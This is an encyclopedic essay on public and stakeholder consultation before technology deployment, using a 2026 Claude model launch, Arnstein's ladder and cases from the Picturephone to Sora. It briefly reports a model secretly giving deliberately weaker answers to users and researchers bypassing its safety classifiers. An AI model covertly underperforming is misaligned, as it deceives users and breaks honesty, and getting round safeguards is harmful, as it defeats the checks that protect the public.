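# Consulting the public and outside stakeholders before deploying powerful technologies

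## What consulting outsiders before deployment means

Consultation before deployment means asking people outside an organisation what they think of its plan to put a technology to use, while their answers can still change the plan. Deployment covers any use that can affect people outside the team that built the technology. Much of the vocabulary comes from planners and environmental regulators, who were arguing about consultation decades before AI companies were.

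People use the word "consulting" broadly. It can describe a company that lends a new model to a few customers, or a government that can stop the launch. One launch in June 2026 included both, along with several kinds of outside involvement in between.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. Anthropic thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it needed two versions. Fable 5, the version for everyone, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for risky requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5, the same model with some of these restrictions lifted, went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

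Anthropic could first have consulted outsiders at the design stage, when a developer decides what to build and which values to train it towards. Anthropic trained the model towards a document it calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the launch, has a heading in its table of contents for consulting saved copies of the model, but none for consulting the public.

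Training involved many more people but gave them less say. Website operators had a real but narrow power of refusal, since they could use a standard instruction file to keep the company's crawler off their pages. Crowd workers engaged through outside platforms compare answers and try to make the company's models misbehave, but neither role includes a say in whether to launch.

The next stage was internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own system for real work before releasing it, or without releasing it at all. Anthropic's staff used the model extensively in this period. Outsiders usually can't tell when this stage has begun, but it can teach a developer a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, and the company then paused access.

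A preview means showing or lending a product to outsiders before general release. Anthropic began its previews in April by giving an earlier model of the same class to a limited group of security specialists under the name Project Glasswing. This was the first step of a staged release, in which a developer gives access to successively larger groups and decides before each step whether to proceed. Before June, Anthropic also gave Fable 5 to some customers and to selected testers, outside experts whom a developer or government picks to try a system early. Many of them did red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that someone can fix the fault. Anthropic reports that outside evaluators' findings contributed to its launch decision.

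After general release, the wider public objected almost at once to a restriction disclosed in the system card. When users asked for help building frontier models, Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help without telling them. Critics complained that a tool should either do what its user asks or make clear that it won't (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, it made the restriction visible. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it conceded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

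A much larger change followed on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed nothing special, since weaker models found the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

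### Five things that pass for consultation

Informing people means telling them what will happen or has happened, as the system card and the notice that access was down both did. It doesn't change who makes the decision.

A developer can learn from users by studying them, without asking them anything. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch new kinds of attack and to see where its classifiers block harmless requests. A user whose blocked request is stored may help change the product without knowing it. Iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems early and correcting them based on how they are used, relies heavily on this kind of learning.

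In product testing, developers ask people about the product itself. Red-teamers find out whether they can break it, and early customers find out whether it is useful. The payments company Stripe, for example, reported that Fable 5 finished in a day a code migration that would have taken a team over two months. A tester's finding can be the deciding factor in a launch, but the developer still makes the decision, and the tester may never hear what the options were.

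Consultation in the strict sense means asking outsiders whether a technology should be released now, in its current form. Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government" comes close to this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the word more loosely, listing consultation with internal and external experts among the sources for its risk assessments. Those experts may well say how dangerous a system is without being asked whether to launch it.

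Consent is agreement that the developer must have before going ahead. Bove (2026), citing Politico, writes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Trump administration asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Unlike that request, the export controls left Anthropic no choice, and Mythos 5 went back to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. An executive order of 2 June had set up what CyberScoop describes as a voluntary framework for sharing frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. Such a framework lets officials see a model early but not block its release.

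### Arnstein's ladder

The standard scale for these differences comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on three federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and defined participation as citizen power. She ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result.

| Rung | Group | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Govern the programme and set the terms on which outsiders may change it |
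| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Outvote officials, or veto their plans |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate, under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise from a few seats while others keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will use them |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Hear about the plan, often too late to affect it |
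| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Attend sessions that aim to correct their own attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Lend their names to a committee that approves what officials want |

Consultation ranks low on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. She objected that officials often offered it alone, with nothing to make them listen. People were also often consulted without being told what they could ask for. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible.

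She did give a case where asking worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the classes and create credit institutions instead.

Higher levels of participation differ in how many seats and how much money residents control. In Philadelphia, an example of partnership, a residents' council won five of eleven places on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month to hire its own organisers and technicians, and the right to hold back any plan until the two sides had settled their differences. In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one places and received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, which Arnstein counted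 as delegated power. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in the programme shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of them angry residents had forced the city to do so.

By Anthropic's own description, the outside testers of Fable 5 reported their results and the company decided, which puts them at about the level of consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The government's order is harder to place, because Arnstein was measuring the power of people who have little, not that of national governments. A launch can therefore face a very strong outside veto while the public gets nothing above tokenism.

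The ladder also ranks participation by how much power citizens have, not by the quality of the outcome. Arnstein called it a simplification, said the real world might need 150 rungs, and noted that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. She took seriously the objections to community control, including that it costs more and can serve local opportunists. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a study that included interviews with staff at AI companies, describes a later version for data and AI with five levels: informing, consulting, involving, collaborating and empowering. This version has no counterpart to Arnstein's manipulation and therapy rungs, so it leaves out exercises that only look like participation.

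### Who the outsiders are

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the decision. Groves and colleagues found little agreement on what "the public" means: political writers tend to mean citizens, technology designers mean current or future users, and in more recent work on AI the term covers everyone a system affects.

The choice matters because users can want the opposite of what the affected public wants. The affected public is everyone who will bear the effects, whether or not they use the technology. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. This interrupts a programmer's work, but it protects someone who has never opened the product and whose bank runs vulnerable software, and that person would probably want the classifiers to block even more.

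Domain experts know the dangers best, and many are also frustrated customers, because the safeguards that protect everyone else keep biologists and security researchers from using the capabilities they most want. Rival firms have the skill to test a competitor's model, but they also stand to gain if it is delayed. Amazon, for example, was working with Anthropic on Project Glasswing, sold access to Claude through its cloud service and built its own models. Its researchers' report set off the suspension, and their finding could be correct and still benefit Amazon.

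Officials are responsible for public safety, but they can also be in conflict with the company consulting them. The Department of Defense had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic had also filed for a stock market listing, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could obstruct it. The company's later offers of cooperation may therefore not reflect a judgement about safety alone.

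### Three reasons to ask

In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued that American risk policy faced a crisis of public confidence that better technical analysis would not resolve. People expected more influence than institutions gave them. Fiorino followed this with a 1990 article surveying five ways to give the public more influence, from public hearings to citizens' review panels. These panels are a form of lay panel, a small group of non-specialists who hear evidence, deliberate and make a recommendation. The usual list of reasons for participation goes back to the 1990 article.

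The substantive reason is that outsiders know things the decision-makers don't, so consulting them improves the decision, as it did in Denver. The instrumental reason is that people resist a decision less when they have had some part in it. The normative reason is that people have a right to be heard about risks that others will impose on them, even if they add no new facts and remain opposed.

Each reason for consulting implies a different test of success. Suppose Anthropic had shown its hidden restriction to a group of outside AI researchers in May. On the substantive test, the consultation succeeds if the company learns of the flaw and fixes it before launch, and one sharp adviser would be enough. On the instrumental test, it succeeds if there is no outcry in June. The company could achieve that by fixing the flaw, or by winning over the few critics with the largest audiences and leaving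 the restriction hidden. On the normative test, it succeeds if the people who would receive the weakened answers had a fair chance to object and got a serious reply. The company could meet this test, keep the restriction, and still face the outcry.

Organisers don't always say which test they have in mind, and they may disagree with each other. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who work on participation in environmental governance and found that they gave different, potentially conflicting reasons for it. The dominant reasons were instrumental or legalistic (the rules require participation). Fiorino's list doesn't include the legalistic reason.

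### The Collingridge dilemma

Another question is when to consult. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

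Both problems also affect consultation. If a developer consults outsiders at the design stage, they have nothing to look at and must guess. After release they can speak from experience, but by then the developer has customers and revenue to protect.

Fable 5 was a mild case because the hidden restriction was software, which the company could change quickly. Few people could have objected to the restriction before the system card described it, but many had done so two days later. Collingridge was thinking of technologies that are slower and harder to change, such as nuclear power and the car.

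Even for those, the dilemma can be less disabling than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of experience and finds classes of risk that societies have managed well. A new factory process may be novel while its pollutants are familiar, so regulators can anticipate the harm. Nuclear power and aviation are too complex to predict fully, but skilled organisations run them at a limited number of sites and can build in layers of protection. The hard cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined, which seems to describe general-purpose AI rather well.

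Collingridge wanted people to keep several technical options open, prefer many small units to a few huge ones, and choose technologies that stay correctable, rather than rely on better forecasting. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite his dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, which is largely about making decisions whose mistakes people can tolerate. His approach suggests asking outsiders early on which mistakes they could live with and which they would need to be able to undo. They can answer this even if they have no idea what a system will do to their work or their town in ten years.

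## How companies have previewed products to outside audiences

Companies usually show a product to outsiders before launch to learn whether it works and whether anyone will buy it, and to get some publicity. Less often, and sometimes only by accident, they learn whether people object to it. They don't usually ask the broader question of which mistakes people could live with.

In a test market, a company sells a product in a few places and measures demand by what people buy before deciding whether to sell it everywhere. A public demonstration is open to anyone and is mainly publicity, although the company can interview visitors afterwards. In a beta test, outside users run a nearly finished version of a product, usually software, in their own settings and report problems.

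These formats mostly reach customers or likely customers, and the rest of the affected public has no obvious place in them.

### The Picturephone

AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, developed the Picturephone, a desk telephone with a camera and a small screen. In 1964, AT&T let the public try it by linking booths at the New York World's Fair to a matching exhibit at Disneyland. Staff at the fair picked visitors at random, let them use the set for about ten minutes and then interviewed them, according to a Bell timeline that Gizmodo reproduces in *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was*. Nearly 700 people answered a survey. *Our love affair with the videophone* reports that most rated the Picturephone highly and 45% saw a need for one at home.

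Arthur Hall, a Bell Labs engineer, described the exhibit as part of a planned experiment. In a 1965 article reprinted in Click Americana's *See the revolutionary Picturephone*, he wrote that Bell needed to know what customers would want "after the novelty has worn off": how often they would call, for how long, and which features they would give up for a lower price. A ten-minute trial at a fair could reveal little about these long-term preferences.

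From June 1964, AT&T also ran public Picturephone booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, which amounted to a test market. At $16 to $27 for three minutes, demand was limited, according to *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology. This didn't show whether people would want a cheaper service. In July 1965, about 35 employees of the chemicals company Union Carbide began using sets at their own desks, much as beta testers would.

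Bell Labs used what it learned to build a completely new Picturephone set, with a zoom control and a mirror that let the camera show a document on the desk. Its engineers described it in *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of the company magazine. Bell placed 41 sets in offices of the manufacturer Westinghouse and called the users' acceptance "enthusiastic". In the same issue, a Bell Labs executive predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the end of the century.

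AT&T began commercial Picturephone service in 1970. The service had 100 subscribers in the United States by 1973 and nine by 1977. AT&T had spent about $500 million on it.

A. Michael Noll, who had done market research at AT&T, argued in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that the videophone failed because most customers had little need to see the person they were talking to, not because of its technology or cost. *Our love affair with the videophone* summarises a 2004 analysis by the marketing scholars Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs, who did count cost among the causes. They added that nobody wanted a set while nobody else had one. The office trials would have hidden this problem, because they gave sets to colleagues who already had reasons to call each other.

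Noll also thought that AT&T had heard the bad news and discounted it. NYU's *The PicturePhone*, an online exhibit about his work, quotes his claim that once top managers commit to a product, "market research will be distorted" to show only the positive findings. He was writing as a disappointed insider two decades later, but his informal polls of lecture audiences suggest how easily a company could fool itself. Some people raised their hands when he asked who would like to see the person on the other end of the line, but almost no one did when he asked who would like to be seen, and several said they would pay extra not to have the service.

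### Lotus MarketPlace

Unlike the Picturephone, which affected few people who didn't buy one, Lotus MarketPlace: Households would have affected about 120 million Americans, most of whom would never have used it. Lotus, which made the popular spreadsheet 1-2-3, and the credit-reporting company Equifax announced the product in 1990. For $695, a small business would get names, addresses and marketing data on compact discs. A new nursery, for example, could print mailing labels for every single-parent family with young children within two miles.

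Before developing their household database, Lotus and Equifax tested the idea on several focus groups and took advice from a well-known privacy expert, according to their statement of 23 January 1991, which Forrette (1991) posted online as *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database*. They left out telephone numbers, actual incomes, credit data and purchase histories. They planned to sell the database only to legitimate businesses and to remove anyone who asked.

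By that January, more than 30,000 people had asked to be removed from the database, and some customers were threatening to stop buying Lotus 1-2-3, as Garfinkel reported in *New Privacy Threats* that April. Lotus and Equifax cancelled the product two months before it was due to ship. Lotus also withdrew a companion database of seven million businesses that was already on sale.

The companies blamed public misunderstanding as well as the cost of meeting privacy concerns. Some protesters did have the facts wrong; Reason quotes one who believed the discs would list people's actual salaries. But the main objection did not depend on such mistakes. According to a report by the NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, consumers objected to companies reusing their personal information without their consent, since the data came from individual credit reports. The safeguards limited what was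 on the discs and who could buy them, but people stayed in the database unless they asked to be removed.

The right to have one's name removed was weaker than it looked, because a company can't easily delete a name from discs already in thousands of offices, as it can from its own central computer. Kling and Allen (1993) made this point in *How the Marriage of Management and Computing Intensifies the Struggle* and suggested that a version on a central computer might have met less resistance. They also thought that a credit-reporting company that didn't also sell spreadsheets might have waited out the complaints. Lotus's president, Jim Manzi, said that the product was "not part of our core business" and not worth a long fight.

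The trade in such data continued. Garfinkel observed that businesses could already get all the information in MarketPlace elsewhere, and that the main difference was the publicity. But Equifax stopped renting mailing lists from its credit files in August 1991, giving up about $11.5 million a year. New York's attorney general had been pressing it to do so, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Equifax to Stop Renting Mailing Lists to Firms* (1991). Its rival TRW said it would keep renting names.

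### The Facebook votes

Unlike the people who wrote to Lotus, Facebook's users were given a formal say, at least on paper. In February 2009 the company changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left the site. After users and privacy groups protested, Facebook backed down and promised to let users comment and vote on future changes.

In *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos reconstructed how Facebook's system for user votes on its policies worked. Facebook published a draft policy and invited comments. If more than 7,000 people commented, a seven-day vote followed. Voters had to accept or reject the whole document, and the result bound the company only if at least 30% of active users took part.

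| Vote | Votes cast | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 0.3% of users | 74% for the new policy | Waived the threshold and adopted it |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 87% for keeping the old policy | Adopted the new one |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88% for keeping the old policy | Adopted the new one and ended voting |

Facebook said before its 2009 governance vote that a turnout below 30% would not count, but it accepted the favourable result anyway, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). It also said it would lower the threshold, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. But the 30% rule still applied in 2012, when a binding vote needed about 318 million people, roughly the population of the United States. Of the three results, only the one that favoured the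 company took effect, while the other two were treated as advisory.

Facebook attributed the low turnout to a lack of interest. Schrage (2012), its head of communications, wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had made "substantial efforts" to reach users by email and through their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the final vote and found people complaining that none of their friends knew about it, or that the notice had landed in a spam folder. They also point to an experiment during the 2010 US elections in which Facebook messages measurably raised turnout among 61 million users, but Facebook didn't use anything as effective for its own vote.

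The 88% figure isn't a reliable measure of what a billion users thought, because the voters were self-selected. If Facebook doubted the sample, it could have polled a random one. Instead, it ended voting, arguing that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality.

Comments may have had slightly more effect than votes. Schrage said that comments and talks with regulators led to clearer wording on privacy controls and on how Facebook shares data with its affiliates. Engelmann and colleagues saw little or no influence on Facebook's decisions. They could both be right if users improved how Facebook explained its policies without changing the policies themselves.

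### Apple's image scanning and Microsoft Recall

Apple and Microsoft had no voting rules to follow when they announced controversial features, but both changed course.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. If an account produced enough matches, Apple staff would review them and could report the user. Apple had already consulted outside cryptographers on whether the system would work as described, and it published their assessments.

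Security researchers and civil liberties groups were more worried that once phones could search for one kind of image, governments could press Apple to search for others. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 to gather more views and abandoned it in December 2022. It did release a companion feature that warns children about nude images in messages, after dropping a plan to notify the parents of younger children.

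Child-protection groups had welcomed the scanning plan. The children in those images had much to gain from it but were far less able to make themselves heard than the people who feared surveillance. A company can learn from a protest that many people object without learning how to weigh their interests against those of people who stay silent.

In May 2024 Microsoft previewed Recall, a feature of a new line of PCs due in June. Recall would take frequent screenshots so that users could search for anything they had seen. Researchers got early versions running and showed that Recall stored text from the screenshots in a database that malicious software could easily copy.

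Microsoft first made Recall optional, with stronger encryption and an identity check to open the archive. A few days later it pulled the feature from the June launch. It sent the redesigned version to members of its beta-testing programme in November 2024 and released it more widely in April 2025. Microsoft could have used that programme before the announcement, when the same fault would have embarrassed it much less.

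The redesign addressed the researchers' main complaint, but it couldn't fully satisfy people who didn't want their computers to keep such an archive at all. It also did little for people who write to Recall users, because the messages they send may end up in an archive they have no setting to switch off.

### Voice Engine and Sora

OpenAI held two previews in 2024 that looked more like consultation. In March it described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It published samples and let a small group of partners use the model, who had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The company said it wanted to start a discussion about synthetic voices, and that this discussion and the trials would help it decide whether and how to release the model widely.

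That is close to consultation in the strict sense, but OpenAI didn't set out a procedure for turning the discussion into a decision. A year later it still hadn't released Voice Engine to the general public. The discussion may have persuaded it to wait, or it may have waited anyway because of worries about fraud and elections. Meanwhile, banks and voters had at least some warning that a short recording was enough to copy a voice.

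In February 2024 OpenAI showed sample clips from Sora, a model that makes video from written descriptions. It gave access to red-teamers and to a group of artists, designers and film-makers, whom it asked for feedback. In November some of the artists put up a web page that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter they complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a very valuable company, that OpenAI had to approve any video they shared, and that the programme was more about publicity than criticism. They said they did not object to AI as an artistic tool.

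OpenAI shut off the artists' access within hours. It replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback. In December it released Sora to paying subscribers.

The artists described something like the bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder, where people lend their names to a decision others have made. Their feedback could still be useful, because they could tell OpenAI which controls they needed and the company could improve the product. The dispute was over what they got in return, and whether people in the programme could criticise it as freely as they could promote it. The programme gave no say to artists outside it who feared losing work to such tools.

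### When a preview changes the product

In these cases, objectors' formal rights mattered less than how much they could harm the company. Facebook reversed itself in February 2009, before users had a vote, but overrode them in 2012 even though they had one by then. The Lotus protesters had no vote either, but some of them bought spreadsheet software, which Lotus sold. The researchers who examined Recall could show on a working copy how an attacker would steal a user's history, and computers that included Recall were about to go on sale.

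Outside feedback also had more effect when the company had little to lose by changing or dropping the product. Lotus could drop a sideline before shipping it, and Microsoft could rewrite software that few customers had yet received. Facebook's data policies were much more closely tied to its income. AT&T had put years of work into the Picturephone, and its trials led it to improve the set but not to cancel the project.

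What people were shown also affected their feedback. The Lotus focus groups considered a concept, and visitors to the World's Fair tried a novelty for ten minutes. The later announcements of MarketPlace, Apple's scanning and Recall described actual products, with dates and technical details, and people outside the companies' chosen panels could examine them. They raised objections that the earlier consultations had missed or failed to resolve.

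These cases don't show how often previews work, because they are famous for having gone wrong in public. Few people outside a company hear about an idea it dropped because of a focus group, or about a product it went ahead with despite objections that no newspaper reported. Garfinkel thought that for every product like MarketPlace that got media attention, dozens of databases got none, and Kling and Allen called such protests "exceptions, rather than the rule".

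## The case for releasing early and learning from use

A preview usually reaches a small, atypical group. A company has to release a product to learn what everyone else will do with it, and OpenAI bases its safety policy of iterative deployment on that fact.

### Why small steps might be safer

The best-known statement of the policy is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without experience. It therefore preferred to release less powerful systems and learn from running them. Small steps would also give governments time to regulate and let people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped this approach would avoid situations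 where humanity has only one chance to get a decision right.

The argument depends on how AI improves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump. In that case, people can learn little from today's systems about the one that matters, and can at best practise being careful. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so that this year's failures are a good guide to next year's. If so, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that this view also suits the company's commercial strategy. OpenAI would probably have released its products even if it had found the safety argument weak.

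Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has kept to the policy as the models have become more capable. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls it one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out. In an August 2026 interview, summarised in Chinese in Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), he defended giving each new model to a vast number of users as soon as possible, so that OpenAI can see where its safety measures fail. He also said that the predicted catastrophe had not happened and that people should update their forecasts. This is good evidence about the systems released so far, but how well it applies to much more capable ones depends on whether progress is as smooth as OpenAI thinks, which its critics dispute.

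Altman admitted in the same interview that he had wrongly expected GPT-4 to overturn the software industry as soon as it came out in 2023, but people went on buying from the same companies and using the same tools. His mistake supports the claim that nobody can foresee a system's effects in a laboratory. It also suggests that much of the time people had to adapt came from the economy's slowness to change, rather than from OpenAI's release schedule.

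Supporters of early release can argue that use by millions of people is the widest consultation there is, and that people's behaviour reveals problems they would never think to mention in a meeting. Strictly speaking, though, consultation comes before a decision. OpenAI could learn from how people used ChatGPT when deciding about its next model, but not when deciding whether to release ChatGPT itself. Use also doesn't imply approval, since a student may use a chatbot because the rest of the class does, while wishing that nobody had one.

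OpenAI doesn't claim that learning from use is enough on its own. In 2023 it called for "public consultation for major decisions", and in *Our principles* Altman writes that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. Neither document sets out a procedure for this.

### Innovation without permission

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that requiring proof that a technology is safe before anyone may try it leaves society knowing less about safety, because people discover both dangers and remedies by trying things. He thought societies facing unknown risks should mostly invest in resilience, the ability to recover from harms that nobody predicted.

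In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues that governments should allow new products unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and should deal with other problems as they arise. This puts the burden of proof on objectors, who usually know much less about an unreleased product than the company does.

OpenAI now uses the word "resilience" too. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, when more than 50,000 people a year, many of them pedestrians, were dying on American roads. The car was also one of the technologies Collingridge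 had in mind when he described his dilemma of control.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

OpenAI traces iterative deployment to its unusually slow release of GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. Chatham House recounts that OpenAI was worried people would use GPT-2 to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November.

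During those nine months, OpenAI gave several universities access for research. Cornell researchers found that readers rated text from the full model as only slightly more credible than text from the previous version. OpenAI reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy of the full model, so withholding it longer would have achieved little.

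Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". An earlier version of OpenAI's safety statement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the company's caution "disproportionate". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected in March 2025 that OpenAI was rewriting its history, since releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons was already iterative deployment. I think Brundage had the stronger argument. The feared harm didn't appear, but nobody knew in February 2019 that it wouldn't, and some of the reassuring evidence came from research done during the delay.

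OpenAI released ChatGPT much more quickly, opening it to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and asking users to report its faults. A million people signed up within five days. Members of the team later told *MIT Technology Review* that the response had surprised them, because they thought of ChatGPT as a more polished version of existing technology.

In some ways the launch worked as the policy was meant to. Teachers learned what a chatbot could do to homework while its essays were still fairly easy to spot, and European legislators, who were still drafting the AI Act, added rules for models of this kind.

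OpenAI's directors had no more warning than the teachers. Helen Toner, who was on the company's controlling non-profit board at the time of the launch, said in 2024 that the board had not been told in advance and had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Three months after the launch, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed the non-profit's power to override any for-profit interests among its safeguards. The directors could not override a launch they didn't know about. If the staff thought ChatGPT was a minor product, they may have seen no need to tell the board. But a policy of small steps relies on the developer to judge how big each step is, and OpenAI misjudged this one badly.

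### Two quick corrections

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a new version of its video model, along with an app for sharing clips. Users needed a living person's permission to put that person's face in a video, but they could use copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out. Clips of SpongeBob and Pikachu soon appeared. On 3 October Altman announced that rights holders would get more control over their characters, similar to the permission rule for faces, and that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with them.

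OpenAI corrected the rule quickly, but it could have discovered the problem without a launch. Film studios have been suing over their characters for decades, and according to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI told some of them about the opt-out rule shortly before release. It could have asked for their views and waited for a reply before launching.

A second problem emerged later in October. Users had been making offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr., whom the rule for living people didn't protect, and OpenAI blocked such videos at the request of King's estate. This is a better example of learning from use, because a careful team could easily have overlooked the dead. But King's family is famous, and the family of someone less well known would have had a harder time getting OpenAI's attention.

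In the other quick correction, Anthropic changed its policy on a hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5. It had planned to weaken the model's answers to certain requests without telling users, by methods such as altering their prompts or adjusting the model's internal workings. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Under the new policy, Fable 5 would refuse those requests or pass them to a less capable model, and notify the user either way.

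The complaints ended the secrecy but left a restriction in place. *Behold Mythos!* still objected to the restriction, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing software.

The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence for learning from use than it appears, because critics could find the restriction in the system card. A user who got a poor answer could not have told whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had just done badly. Anthropic could have drawn much the same criticism by publishing that page of the system card before launch.

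### People who never agreed to take part

Doctors who test a drug must tell their subjects about the risks and let them leave the trial. A chatbot's users accept terms of service, which few of them read, and may not realise that the company is using them to find out what its product does. People who never use the chatbot haven't accepted even those terms.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts that some effects of a technology appear only once people use it, which makes its introduction a kind of social experiment. He lists sixteen conditions for conducting such an experiment responsibly. Among other things, there should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, the developer should increase the scale gradually and be willing to stop, and the subjects should know about the experiment, have some influence over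 it and be able to withdraw.

Iterative deployment meets the conditions about monitoring and stopping fairly well. Users can also withdraw, at least if their employer or school lets them. But OpenAI had a reasonable way to learn what studios would think of Sora 2's copyright rule before releasing it. And people who appear in a fake video, or who get a call from a scammer using a cloned voice, can't withdraw because they never used the app.

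Sam Altman argues that restricting access to AI also harms people. In an interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, Altman said he would not give up wide access even to guarantee no major hacks or scams. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI, and thinks people who are shut out lose control over their own future.

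He may well be right about the total, but the gains and losses fall on different people. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam didn't choose to use the technology, and she gets nothing from the hour a day it saves a programmer who did. She would at least need some way to tell the developer what happened.

### Collecting reports after release

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) proposes such a channel. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a specific bad experience. An administrator would pool the reports over time, look for patterns and act on certain ones. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

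In one example, a charity collects reports from people who have applied to a bank for a loan. A single refusal means little, but if the reports together show that the bank's algorithm turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, the charity can start gathering evidence for a discrimination case. In another example, a hospital collects clinicians' corrections to an AI note-taking tool and finds that the tool tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital can then warn its staff and tell the manufacturer.

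Companies already respond to complaints on social media, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Dai and colleagues point out that this works best for faults that affect nearly everyone and produce funny or shocking posts. Complaints about a fault that harms a few people in a dull way may never spread. Other ways of finding faults also have gaps. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories, and bounty schemes usually fix bugs one at a time. Anthropic's Clio, which sorts conversations with Claude into groups, can show what people use the model for, but it doesn't collect their complaints.

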